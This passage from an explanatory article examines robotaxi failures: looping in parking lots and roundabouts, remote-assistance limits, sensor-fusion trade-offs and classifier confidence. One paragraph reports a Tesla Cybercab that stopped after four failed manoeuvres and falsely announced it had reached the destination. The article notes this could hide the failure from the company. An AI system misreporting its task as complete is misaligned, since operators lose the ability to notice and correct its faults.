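| 20, passing exit B | Expired | 1,220 | 1,440 | A |
| 40, back at exit A | Yes, again | 1,800 | 1,460 | B |

The car sets off for exit B, but five seconds before it gets there, the penalty on exit A expires and A ranks first again. The car drives past B, returns to A, finds it blocked, and starts over. At every moment it is following the route that ranks best on its current scores, so a check of any single decision would find nothing wrong. Eight laps take 5 minutes and 20 seconds, but this is close to Waymo's figure only because the example takes its lap time from Johns's ride.

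The car keeps circling if two conditions hold. The penalty has to expire before the car reaches exit B, and leaving by B has to be more than 20 seconds slower than leaving by A, because the car needs 20 seconds to drive from B back to A. Many parking lots would meet the second condition. The first depends on a timer, so the same software could work in a large lot and fail in a small one, or the other way round.

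The car might treat exit A as blocked because of an overhanging branch, or a pair of boxes like those that stopped the Apollo planner beside an empty lane. The fault would then begin in how the car classifies the object or judges the harm it could do, though to a passenger it would look like a bad route. The car could also loop because its map lacks the link between the lot and the street, or because it keeps failing to find a gap to move into the exit lane. The agent's remark about a routing issue would fit any of these causes.

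### What would break the loop

Several changes would get the car out of this lot even with exit A blocked throughout. The table shows how much time the car would lose with each one, compared with leaving immediately through exit A if it were clear.

| Change | Result | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car circles for as long as exit A looks blocked | No limit |
| The penalty lasts 25 seconds | It leaves by exit B on the first lap | 4 min 20 s |
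| The penalty doubles in length after each failed attempt | It leaves by exit B on the second lap | 5 min |
| On reaching exit A for the third time, the car asks for remote help, and an agent takes a minute to mark the exit closed | It leaves by exit B on the fourth lap | 6 min 20 s |

A longer penalty looks best here, but it is a poor choice for a brief obstacle, such as a car that will finish backing out of a space in half a minute. A robotaxi with the longer penalty takes a detour of more than four minutes, while one with a short penalty does one extra lap, finds the exit clear and loses 40 seconds. Doubling the penalty after each failure is a good compromise because it gives the obstacle one lap to clear, but it works only if the planner keeps a record of earlier attempts.

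None of these changes helps if exit A is the only way out. In that case, the car should wait near the exit, where it would at least detect when the way was clear, and ask for help if the exit stayed blocked.

### Thirty-seven laps, and two Cybercabs

Two days after Johns's ride, somebody posted a video of an empty Waymo going round a roundabout and wrote that it had done 37 laps. The video is only a few seconds long, according to Newser's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Can't Escape a Roundabout*, so the only evidence for that number is the poster's claim. At 40 seconds a lap, 37 laps would have taken nearly 25 minutes. Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* noted that it was unclear how the loop ended.

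Waymo confirmed that nobody was on board and said it had already sent its fleet a software update to fix the problem, according to Hill. Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* places this car in Arizona too. The two cars made similar loops in the same state, the videos are from the same week, and software updates followed. This suggests a common fault, possibly introduced by a particular software release, but Waymo hasn't confirmed any connection.

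The closest match to the routing example involves Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened to Tesla's customers in Austin in September 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026). A few weeks later, a passenger named David Moss was in one in a parking lot where roadworks had closed the normal exit. He had doubts about the technology and wanted to see what the car would do. It drove up to the closed exit and then circled the lot for about seven minutes, according to Sözcü's *'Bizi otoparka hapsetti' Tesla'nın sürücüsüz taksisi yolcuyu esir aldı*, a Turkish newspaper report based on Moss's posts.

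The construction workers moved a vehicle to clear a path, but the Cybercab kept circling. In the routing example, the car would have left on its next lap once exit A was clear. Perhaps the new gap still looked too narrow, or the software kept treating the exit as closed long after it had opened. The second error would be the opposite of a penalty expiring too soon. The car eventually told Moss to get out. Tesla's support staff reset the driving system, which took about seven more minutes, and Moss thought they had probably changed the route as well. Moss gave the only account of the ride.

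Another Cybercab ended its trip much sooner, in the parking lot of the passenger's hotel in Austin. The passenger, a computer engineer, had ordered it there in September 2026. Builders had closed one of the lanes at the hotel, and the car didn't use the one that was still open. It drove forwards and backwards four times, stopped and announced that it had reached the destination, according to the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, which based *Пастка на готельній парковці* on a Futurism article.

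If that account is right, something ended the loop, perhaps a limit on the number of attempts. Stopping after four tries is reasonable, but the software should then have treated the trip as a failure, with a call to support or another car for the passenger. A false arrival could also hide the problem from Tesla, because nobody has a reason to investigate a trip that the software records as complete.

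A route planner can also produce an absurd trip that doesn't loop. A third Cybercab passenger expected a ten-minute ride across Austin and spent 70 minutes in the car, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla Cybercab*. The car followed a railway line south until it could cross on a bridge. Commenters guessed that it was avoiding level crossings, which Tesla hasn't confirmed. If they are right, the planner worked as designed, since the 70-minute route may have been the best one left after every level crossing was removed from the graph.

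### The lot where Waymos honked at each other

In the summer of 2024, Waymo parked and recharged its taxis between rides in a San Francisco lot at 2nd and Harrison streets, beneath the windows of some apartment buildings. From 28 July, the cars there kept setting off one another's horns, often before dawn, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, to prevent low-speed collisions. The company's director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, joined a resident's livestream of the lot to apologise. He said the feature made sense on public roads but had an unintended effect in parking lots, according to *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024). A horn prevents a collision when a human driver hears it and stops,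 so it mostly produces noise in a full lot where every car is a Waymo and many are reversing.

The repair took several attempts. On the first night after a software patch, some cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac beside the building, where they backed up and honked. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars. After a couple of quiet days, so many taxis came back at once that they queued in the street. One reversed, the car behind it honked and reversed too, and the cars further back did the same, according to The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*.

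The Verge's account suggests that the patch silenced the horns only inside the lot, so the honking moved to the street outside. If the update after Johns's ride was also local, such as removing one bad link from the map, it would have kept cars from getting stuck at that roundabout but not at a similar one a mile away.

Each car reacted sensibly to the one in front, and the loop arose only when the cars were together, so no single car was stuck in the way Johns's was. Testing one car at a time in an ordinary parking lot wouldn't have revealed the loop. Waymo told Pena that it would love to have a feature that identifies its own vehicles, which would let a car stay silent when another Waymo reverses towards it.

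### What remote staff can and can't do

In the routing example, an agent can end the loop by marking exit A as closed. Waymo's "fleet response" staff can do this. They can tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path, according to a company post quoted by The Autopian. The car's software evaluates the advice and still does the driving.

Johns was speaking to rider support, a different team. Waymo told TechCrunch that rider support agents answer passengers' questions and can contact them when the car reports a problem, but can't directly control the driving, according to All Global News' *Waymo Robotaxi Loop*, a rewritten version of the TechCrunch story. It isn't public whether anyone from fleet response worked on Johns's car. The division of labour would explain why the agent seemed so powerless, since she may not have been able to change the route herself.

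A circling car may also not send a request for help. Remote assistance usually starts with such a request, sent when the car encounters something unfamiliar. A car doing laps always has a valid route and keeps moving, so it needs separate software to detect the repetition. Waymo apparently had something like this, because the agent had received a notification, but we don't know how many laps it took to trigger it.

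Help from staff may not last if it leaves the cause in place. In 2023 a passenger in a Cruise robotaxi called the company after the car strayed from its route. The representative said staff had reprogrammed it to go to the original destination. The car headed the right way for a while, then began the same detour again, according to Fortune (2023). Resetting the car's destination in the routing example would fail in the same way, because the first blocked exit would start the cycle again.

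Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. If a typical request takes a minute, they can handle 4,200 an hour, which is plenty when few cars need help. But if a power cut made 1,000 cars in one city each send a request every ten minutes, the agents would receive 6,000 an hour, and some cars would have to wait in the road for an answer.

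Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a blackout, but some asked a person to confirm that it was safe. Waymo said the spike in requests caused delays and added to the congestion, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In a filing with California's utilities regulator, the company said it knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars by hand at the height of the outage. It also argued that without an expert review of each stop, nobody could be certain that the car had needed the help it received.

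Passengers can also have trouble reaching support. One couple frightened by their Waymo on a highway pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Sometimes a robotaxi needs a human driver. When the highway patrol turned traffic around on one California road, a Waymo employee told an emergency dispatcher that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around" and asked for officers to drive it away, according to The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. At the scene of a shooting in 2026, an officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo and nearly a minute more to switch off the driving system and move the car, Axios reported. A Cybercab has no controls that an officer could use, which is why one of the workers who tried to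 help Moss couldn't move the car. Tesla has an on-screen joystick for moving Cybercabs around charging stations, but only staff may use it, and the software blocked a passenger who tried, according to 24tv.ua.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, thinks passengers should have an emergency stop that is easy to reach. According to All Global News, she told TechCrunch she was surprised the agent had asked Johns to use his phone in an urgent situation. Phones can lose their connection, and people under stress struggle with unfamiliar apps. Waymo does offer a pull-over button, both on the passenger screen and in the app.

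An emergency stop button halts the car wherever it is, which is fine in a parking lot but dangerous in the middle lane of a freeway. A pull-over button avoids that danger by waiting for a safe place, but it relies on the same software that may have gone wrong. The pull-over button seems to have worked for Johns, but it might not work in a car that had lost track of its position.

### Why parking lots and airports are hard

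On a street, lane markings and kerbs largely determine where a car can go. Many parking lots have neither between the rows, so mapmakers have to decide which paths across the asphalt count as roads and how they connect. A mistake in the map of a city's street grid usually adds a block or two to a taxi's trip, but if a parking lot has only two exits and the map omits one, the taxi has to leave by the other.

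Parking lots are also mostly private, and an owner can close an exit or add an island without telling anyone. As with chains across entrances, a stored map can't stay current with these changes. The closures in both Cybercab cases were temporary, and human drivers handle temporary closures by looking for another gap or following the car in front.

Multi-storey car parks make it harder for a car to work out where it is. Satellite positioning needs signals from at least four satellites, and concrete decks block most of them. The car can measure its own movement by counting wheel turns, but an error of 1% over a 300-metre ramp comes to 3 metres, about the width of a lane. Matching lidar data to the stored map helps less here than on a street, because rows of identical columns look much the same from one column farther along. Each level also resembles the one below, so the software can place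 the car on the wrong level and route it towards a ramp that isn't there.

None of this explains Johns's loop very well. The reports describe a traffic island, not a garage, and there is no sign that the car had lost track of its position, although Johns joked that it had "said to heck with GPS".

Airports also have crowded kerbs. A terminal with 20 pickup spaces can handle 600 cars an hour if each car stays for two minutes. If each stays for four minutes because passengers can't tell which of several identical white cars is theirs, the number falls to 300 and the queue spills back into the through lanes. Airport staff then wave drivers on, and a driverless car has to recognise the gesture.

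Robotaxi companies have expanded into airports slowly. At Sky Harbor, Waymo served a station on the airport's train line before it served the terminals, which let it avoid the busiest kerbs at first. San José's airport followed in 2025, and in January 2026 Waymo announced that it would start taking passengers to and from San Francisco International, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Tesla's first robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 avoided airports, highways and complex intersections, according to The American Bazaar. For football games and concerts at Allegiant Stadium in Las Vegas, Waymo has arranged its own signposted pickup and drop-off area so that its cars can avoid the crowded kerb.

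Johns's ride is the best-known failure on a robotaxi trip to an airport, but the car looped near his pickup, so the ride isn't evidence of trouble at the terminals. An airport would, however, complicate one fix for such loops, which is to count laps and call for remote help after a set number. Drivers who find the kerb full often circle the terminal and try again, and a robotaxi may have to do the same. If there is a free space on half of all laps, one pickup in eight will still be without a space after three laps. A counter that called for help after three laps would raise a false alarm for each of those pickups, so the software would also have to record why the car was circling.

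## Why do several kinds of sensor not prevent these errors?

In early 2026 Waymo's robotaxis carried 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Crypto News Navigator. Taxis with much the same equipment had already hit the telephone pole in Phoenix and circled the parking lot with Johns on board. Extra sensors make a car less likely to miss an object altogether. The size of this benefit depends on how the software combines their data and on whether the sensors tend to fail at the same time. A car can still respond wrongly to an object that all of its sensors have detected.

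### Where the software combines the data

Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, sort fusion methods by what the software combines: raw data, learned features or finished decisions.

Raw-data fusion, or early fusion, merges the measurements before the software looks for objects. A method called PointPainting comes close to this. It projects each lidar point onto the camera image and attaches the image software's scores for that pixel, so the point has a likely type as well as a position. Early fusion keeps even the faintest evidence, but the sensors must be almost perfectly aligned in both position and time. If a camera is turned by just 1° relative to the lidar, a point 30 metres away lands 52 centimetres to one side. That is more than the width of a telephone pole, so the pole's points would take their type from the wall behind it. At 30 miles an hour, a delay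 of a tenth of a second between the sensors shifts everything by 1.3 metres. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) adds that a network trained on stacked raw data may learn to ignore the weaker sensor.

In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features, which are numbers that summarise things like edges, heights and textures. The software often lays these out on a grid of the ground seen from above, and another network finds the objects in the combined grid. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach. It keeps much of the faint evidence without needing to match every pixel to a point. However, the final network comes to depend on the mix of features it had in training, and engineers can't easily trace an error back to one sensor.

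Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and merges the finished lists of objects. It still works if one sensor fails, as *DecoratingFusion* (2025) points out, but it combines the least detailed information and often performs poorly. For example, suppose the software starts with a 10% chance that a pole stands at some spot, and each sensor's data is six times as likely if there is a pole as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, either sensor alone raises the chance to 40%, and both together raise it to 80%. If each detector lists only objects that are at least 50% likely, the pole appears on neither list, so it is missing from the merged list too.

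*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, concludes that no single level of sensor fusion is best for every system. It considers early fusion the best option only when the sensors are perfectly aligned and the computer can handle all the data.

### When one cause blinds every sensor

The usual argument for several kinds of sensor is that they rarely all fail together. If a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same hazard one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

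Sensors that fail independently might all miss the same object in only one case in a million. If a shared cause also blinds all of them in 0.1% of cases, the joint miss rate becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. That is roughly a thousand times higher, although each sensor's own miss rate barely changes.

| Number of sensors | Missed per million hazards, unrelated failures | Missed per million hazards, with the shared cause |
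|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When the sensors' errors share a cause, adding a second sensor helps a great deal, a third removes about a tenth of the remaining misses, and a fourth makes almost no difference. After that, engineers gain more by finding the shared cause than by buying more sensors.

Common conditions can impair several kinds of sensor at once. Heavy snow scatters both daylight and laser pulses, and a parked lorry hides whatever is behind it from every sensor on the car. Security researchers have shown that an object with a carefully chosen shape can escape detection by both camera and lidar, because its shape affects both the image and the point cloud. Telephone poles are not designed to do this, but the finding weakens the assumption that the two sensors fail independently.

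The shared cause can also be in the software. All the sensors may feed one network trained on one set of labelled examples. If those examples include no chains across driveways, the network may discard a chain that every sensor has registered.

Proving that sensors fail independently is difficult. A company can measure a single sensor's miss rate of 1% with a few thousand hazards. But to show with 95% confidence that all the sensors miss the same hazard less than once per million hazards, it would need about three million hazards without a single joint miss.

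### Any alarm, or only when the sensors agree?

Sensors also raise false alarms. Suppose each of the three reports a hazard in 1% of scenes where the road is clear, again for unrelated reasons. The software needs a rule for when to treat a report as real.

| The car brakes if | Real hazards missed | False alarms per 10,000 clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports a hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 297 |
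| At least two sensors report it | 1 in 3,400 | 3 |
| All three sensors report it | 1 in 34 | 0.01 |

A car that acts on an alarm from any of its sensors has nearly three times as many false positives as a car with a single sensor, while one that acts only when all its sensors agree has nearly three times as many misses. Clear scenes also vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If a car meets one real hazard for every 10,000 clear scenes, acting on any alarm produces about 300 needless stops for each justified one. About 0.3% of alarms would then be correct. Under the braking rule, that is still enough to justify stopping for a possible pedestrian, but not for a possible stopped car.

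Requiring two out of three sensors to detect an object assumes that all three are equally good at detecting it. If radar gets almost nothing back from a plastic bollard, the camera and the lidar must both detect it, and the miss rate rises from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 50. The software should therefore give each sensor a weight that depends on the object and the weather. A feature-level network learns such weights from its training data, which works as long as that data includes similar situations.

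The same thing can also cause a false alarm in more than one kind of sensor. Steam from a manhole shows up in camera images and reflects laser pulses, so two of the three kinds of sensor may indicate that the car should brake when nothing solid is there.

### What a gull, a bollard and a pole return

The table below compares the data each sensor collects on four objects. It assumes the illustrative lidar from earlier sections and a 17-megapixel camera with 5,000 pixels across a 60° view. The radar column gives reflectivity as an area, and a larger area means a stronger echo.

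| Object at 30 m | Camera pixels | Lidar points | Radar reflectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, 0.4 × 0.15 m | 1,500 | 5 | About 0.01 m², typical of a bird |
| Plastic bollard, 0.1 × 0.9 m | 2,300 | 8 | Unknown, probably low |
| Person, 0.5 × 1.7 m | 21,500 | 78 | About 0.3 m² |
| Wooden pole, 0.3 m wide, lowest 3 m | 22,800 | 82 | Perhaps 0.4 m², an estimate |

A gull that reflects five lidar points covers about 1,500 pixels in the camera image, which is plenty for recognising a bird in good light. At dusk, those pixels may hardly differ from the grey asphalt around them. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, but five points could just as easily come from a crumpled bag.

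The radar value for a person comes from Gilbert, Zoratti and colleagues (1997), in *Characterization and Evaluation of a Prototype Forward-Looking Automotive Radar*, a study for NHTSA. They placed eight objects on a turntable and measured the echo from every side. A Jeep's flat side returned as much as a reflector of about 16,000 square metres, while a stop sign fell to 0.06 square metres at its weakest angle, well below a person. Flat metal reflects radar like a mirror, so when it is turned away from the radar, most of the signal goes elsewhere. They tested at 94 gigahertz, whereas car radars now use about 77, but they expected average values to change little between the two.

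*Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* (Rahman and Robertson, 2018) gives a typical radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres for a bird, about a thirtieth of a person's. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect a person at 100 metres would detect a bird only within about 42 metres. A dozen gulls together would average 0.12 square metres, more than a third of a person's cross-section. A simple radar, like clustering software, may register the flock as a single object large enough to seem hazardous.

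Rahman and Robertson flew a hawk, two owls and an eagle past their radars and could detect the wingbeats in the echoes. Wingbeats are a very good clue that an object is a bird, but a standing gull doesn't produce them. A bird's echo also fluctuates significantly as the bird changes its orientation, according to *In-flight RCS measurements of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* (2019).

Gilbert and colleagues did not measure telephone poles or plastic bollards. The textbook optics estimate for the reflectivity of a smooth vertical cylinder is roughly π × radius × distance, which gives 14 square metres for a metal pole 0.3 metres wide and 30 metres away. Dry wood reflects perhaps 3% of a radar wave that meets it head-on, so a wooden pole of the same size at that distance would have a reflectivity of about 0.4 square metres. The figure would be higher if the wood were damp and lower if the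 pole leaned.

A hollow plastic post is harder to estimate because part of the radar wave passes through it. In *Detecting Passive Radar Reflectors for Automotive Applications*, Autioniemi, Konttaniemi and Händel used a plastic pole only as a stand for reflectors meant to produce a strong echo. A Continental car radar still failed to detect one of the reflectors, while a Texas Instruments radar detected it, so two sensors of the same kind can give different results for the same object.

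### Why car radar often discounts stationary objects

Radar uses the change in an echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching. If a car is travelling at 65 miles an hour and an object ahead approaches it at the same speed, the object is standing still.

Roads are full of stationary objects, and most are harmless. Gilbert and colleagues found that guard rails on bends and bridges over the road produced strong returns that could cause false alarms. The main difficulty is judging height. A sign 5 metres above the radar is less than 3° above the horizontal at 100 metres, so a simple radar with poor vertical resolution can't distinguish it from a stopped lorry in the lane. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) also connects the problem of stationary objects to overhead structures. It adds that small metal objects a car can drive over,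 such as manhole covers, affect radar too, and that such objects caused two needless stops during test drives by the driver-assistance company comma.ai.

Engineers of driver-assistance systems have often set the software to discount stationary radar returns, especially at high speed, because the car would otherwise brake for every overhead sign. Volvo's manual for its Pilot Assist system warned that if the car in front left the lane, the system would ignore a stationary vehicle beyond it and accelerate. Engineers accepted this risk partly because the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

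A filter of this kind would keep a gull flying towards the car and discard a telephone pole, so adding such a radar to a car with poor cameras would do little to protect it from poles, chains or bollards. A robotaxi with lidar needs the filter less because it can measure the height of a stationary object directly. Waymo describes its current radar as an imaging radar, which tracks the size of objects as well as their speed. There is no sign that a radar filter played a part in the Phoenix crash.

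### Cyclists on the back of a van

A second sensor is most useful when it measures what the first can't. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes a van with a picture of cyclists on its rear doors. Researchers at Cognata, which builds driving simulators, found that image-recognition software labelled the pictured cyclists as real.

With lidar the error is easy to catch. All the points on the printed cyclists lie in the same plane as the van's doors, whereas a real cyclist riding behind the van would stand out from it by a metre or more. The software can then drop the cyclists and keep the van. A car with only cameras can detect that the printed cyclists never pedal or move relative to the van, but it needs several frames to do so.

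The same comparison would catch a shadow that looks like an obstacle, because lidar would measure a flat road there. Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, said that lidar "cannot sense glass", that radar "senses mainly metal" and that images can fool a camera. His remark about radar is a bit too strong, because Gilbert and colleagues got a radar echo from a person. But his general point holds for all these cases, where the car misjudges whether something is there and its sensors fail for different reasons.

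### What happens to fusion when a sensor fails

The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists backup in case of sensor failure as one advantage of fusion. Recent experiments show that a fused system doesn't provide this backup automatically.

Many of them use nuScenes, which *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes as a public collection of 20-second drives recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion and their own modification of it, Grace-BEV, on versions of this data with simulated faults and weather. BEVFusion is a well-known detector that combines camera and lidar features on an overhead grid. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a detector finds objects in the right place without false detections.

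| Condition | Camera only | Lidar only | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Darkest night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Heaviest fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Second-heaviest snow | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Heaviest snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| No camera data | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| No lidar data | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |

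At night and in fog, the combined detector beats both of the others. The last row shows that BEVFusion scored zero without lidar, even though its cameras were working perfectly. A camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained as part of Grace-BEV scored 32.6 on the same scenes, so the images contained useful information that the fused network couldn't use. The fused network had learned to rely on lidar, and the empty lidar features corrupted the grid that both sensors shared.

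In the second-heaviest snow, BEVFusion did worse than a detector using lidar alone. The single-sensor detectors have different designs, so small differences in performance are weak evidence, but this result fits the same pattern of one bad sensor spoiling the other's data. In the heaviest snow, all the detectors failed, as in the shared-cause calculation.

A simple remedy is to remove one sensor at random during training, but this raised BEVFusion's score without lidar from 0 to only 12.1 and lowered its score with no faults from 66.9 to 56.1. Grace-BEV does better by first training a camera pathway that doesn't need lidar, then training a small network to set how much weight that pathway gets. In a test where about half of the objects lost their lidar points, as might happen with a chain or a very dark object, it raised BEVFusion's score from 34.3 to 59.9. *SARFusion* (2026) similarly uses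 separate camera, lidar and fused branches, with software that switches between them according to the scene.

Cameras and radar show the opposite imbalance. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion methods on nuScenes with eight kinds of disturbance to the images and three to the radar data. Even moderate camera disturbances badly reduced performance, while the radar disturbances did much less harm, particularly to object detection. The networks probably rely so little on radar that its quality hardly matters, in which case it can't compensate when the cameras fail.

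These scores don't show how well robotaxis would perform, because companies can train on far more data and can stop a car whose lidar has failed. The scores also can't be compared freely with one another. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that each benchmark simulates faults in its own way. It also cites MultiCorrupt, a set of ten kinds of degradation, as evidence that robustness depends strongly on how a system fuses its sensor data.

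Good sensing doesn't guarantee good classification. *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector that uses cameras and lidar, scores 85.6 on nuScenes for traffic cones but only 32.8 for construction vehicles. Excavators return many times more lidar points than cones, but they come in many more shapes and their centres are harder to locate, which lowers the score.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how many kinds of sensor a driverless car needs. In a talk covered by Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepted that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he said that for a driverless car that should be much safer than a person, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". In other words, a camera-only system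 may improve quickly at first and then stop improving before it is safe enough. He called the sensors complementary and "not backups to each other", although in his example of a leaf blocking a camera, another sensor does act as a backup.

Waymo is cutting the number of sensors while keeping all three kinds. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its newest system, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Dolgov expects the cost argument against lidar to weaken as prices fall.

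Tesla bases its case for relying on cameras on the fact that people drive with their eyes. In January 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, described self-driving as an AI problem, not a sensor problem, according to Crypto News Navigator. Elon Musk has said that lidar becomes worthless once software can recognise everything in a camera image. 9to5Google argues that lidar alone can't reveal whether an object on the road is a plastic bag or a tyre. That is a fair criticism of a car with only lidar, but Waymo's cars also have cameras.

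In August 2025 Musk went further, writing in a post quoted by Electrek that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" The snow results give his worry some support, because adding blinded cameras to lidar seems to have made detection worse. But the software can weigh each sensor by how reliable it is at that moment, as Grace-BEV is designed to do, instead of always picking one. A camera-only car also has to resolve conflicts, with one less way to do so because it has no lidar. Its software may detect an obstacle in one camera frame but not in the next, or not in a neighbouring camera's image.

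Musk also claimed that this conflict was why Waymos couldn't drive on highways. By February 2026, Waymo said its service included an "expanding network of freeways".

The crash data doesn't settle the dispute over lidar. Electrek (August 2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. If that is right, it counts against Tesla's system as a whole. But Tesla and Waymo also differ in their maps, software and experience, so a difference in their crash rates can't be attributed to lidar alone. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said his company's system couldn't be compared statistically with another because there were no comparable safety metrics.

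A fairer test would run the same company's software over the same drives with and without lidar, retraining it each time. Zhang and colleagues' results are a small version of this test. Their camera-only detector scored 32.6 and their complete system scored 68.3. The gap favours lidar, but the score depends on locating objects precisely, which lidar does best, and Tesla trains its software on far more video than nuScenes contains.

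### Which errors could better sensors have prevented?

Tesla stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek. These sensors measure short distances with sound, and many cars use them for parking. They might well have helped a Tesla robotaxi avoid the wooden pole it reversed into at 1 mile an hour. But they wouldn't have guaranteed it, since a Waymo in Phoenix, with far more sensors, also hit a pole.

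The other cases vary more, and the judgements in this table are inferences from the available accounts.

| Case | Would better sensing have helped? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| nuTonomy and the gulls | Yes | Sharper data would separate the birds sooner |
| Teslas braking for shadows | Probably | Lidar would measure a flat road |
| Teslas hitting chains | Perhaps | It would help if the software missed the chain |
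| Zoox cars braking for cyclists | Probably not | The company described over-caution and a wrong prediction |
| Waymos and closing gates | Probably not | The gates were large, and the cars seem to have misjudged their movement |
| Tesla and the Austin bollards | Probably not | The car stopped for them first |
| Waymo and the Phoenix pole | Only if it misidentified the pole | The car had detected the pole but scored it too low |
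| Waymo circling the parking lot | Probably not | The account points to routing |

Wei and colleagues write fusion as a formula, Z = Ω(D; θ), where D is the sensor data, θ is what the software has learned, and Z is its estimate of the scene. This helps explain the lower half of the table. Adding a sensor improves D, but the harm of hitting a pole isn't in D, so the software has to infer it from θ. If Waymo's software mistook the pole for a plant, a sharper image might have corrected that mistake and the damage score that followed from it. If it recognised the pole and still gave it a low damage score, better data wouldn't have helped.

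More precise sensors might even have supported the mistake in the map. The strip of ground along the alley was flat and level with the road, so a better lidar would have measured a drivable surface between the poles.

Sensor data from any given moment may not show a route error. On the eighth lap of a parking lot, the cameras and lidar record much the same scene as on the first, and the software may identify every object in it correctly.

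## What happens when an object fits none of the car's classes?

Perception software usually picks an object's type from a fixed list that engineers choose before training the software. A car can therefore have a sharp image of a flock of gulls but no suitable type for the birds. The result depends on how the software turns its measurements into a type.

### How a classifier divides its confidence

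A common kind of classifier gives every type on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The usual formula, softmax, is

share of a type = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all types

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the list contains only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and the car meets a flock of gulls. With invented scores, the result is:

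| Type | Score | Share | Share if the list also has "other", with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 53% | 22% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| Sign | 0 | 7% | 3% |
| Other | Not on the list | – | 59% |

With the shorter list, the software reports a vehicle with 53% confidence. This percentage depends only on the differences between the scores, so if the flock looked far less like all four types and every score fell by 10, "vehicle" would still get 53%. The percentage therefore measures only how well "vehicle" fits compared with the other three types, even if none of the four fits well.

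Adding an "other" class helps, but the classifier has to learn it from examples, and no set of examples can cover everything that isn't a vehicle, a person or a sign. The classifier also still gives the flock an 8% chance of being a pedestrian, far above the 0.1% at which the braking rule would stop the car.

Some classifiers instead score each type separately, so an unfamiliar object can get a low score for all of them. The software may then drop the object, so that the planner treats the road as empty. *Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026) describes video-labelling software with two modes. In one, a pixel gets no label if no type passes a threshold, while in the other every pixel must take a type from the list.

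### What the public lists leave out

Companies keep their cars' class lists private, but public research datasets show what such lists can look like. nuTonomy, whose cars slowed for gulls in Boston, also made the nuScenes dataset and recorded more than half of it there. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) defined 23 types of object for people to draw boxes around, but used only ten of them to score detectors. The Waymo Open Dataset has four separate lists, according to Waymo's *Perception* page.

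| List | Birds | Poles | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, boxes (23 types) | Under "animal" | No | Yes |
| nuScenes, scored detection task (10 types) | No | No | No |
| Waymo, 3D boxes (4 types) | No | No | No |
| Waymo, camera boxes (3 types) | No | No | No |
| Waymo, lidar points (23 types) | No | Yes | No |
| Waymo, camera pixels (28 types) | Yes | Yes | No |

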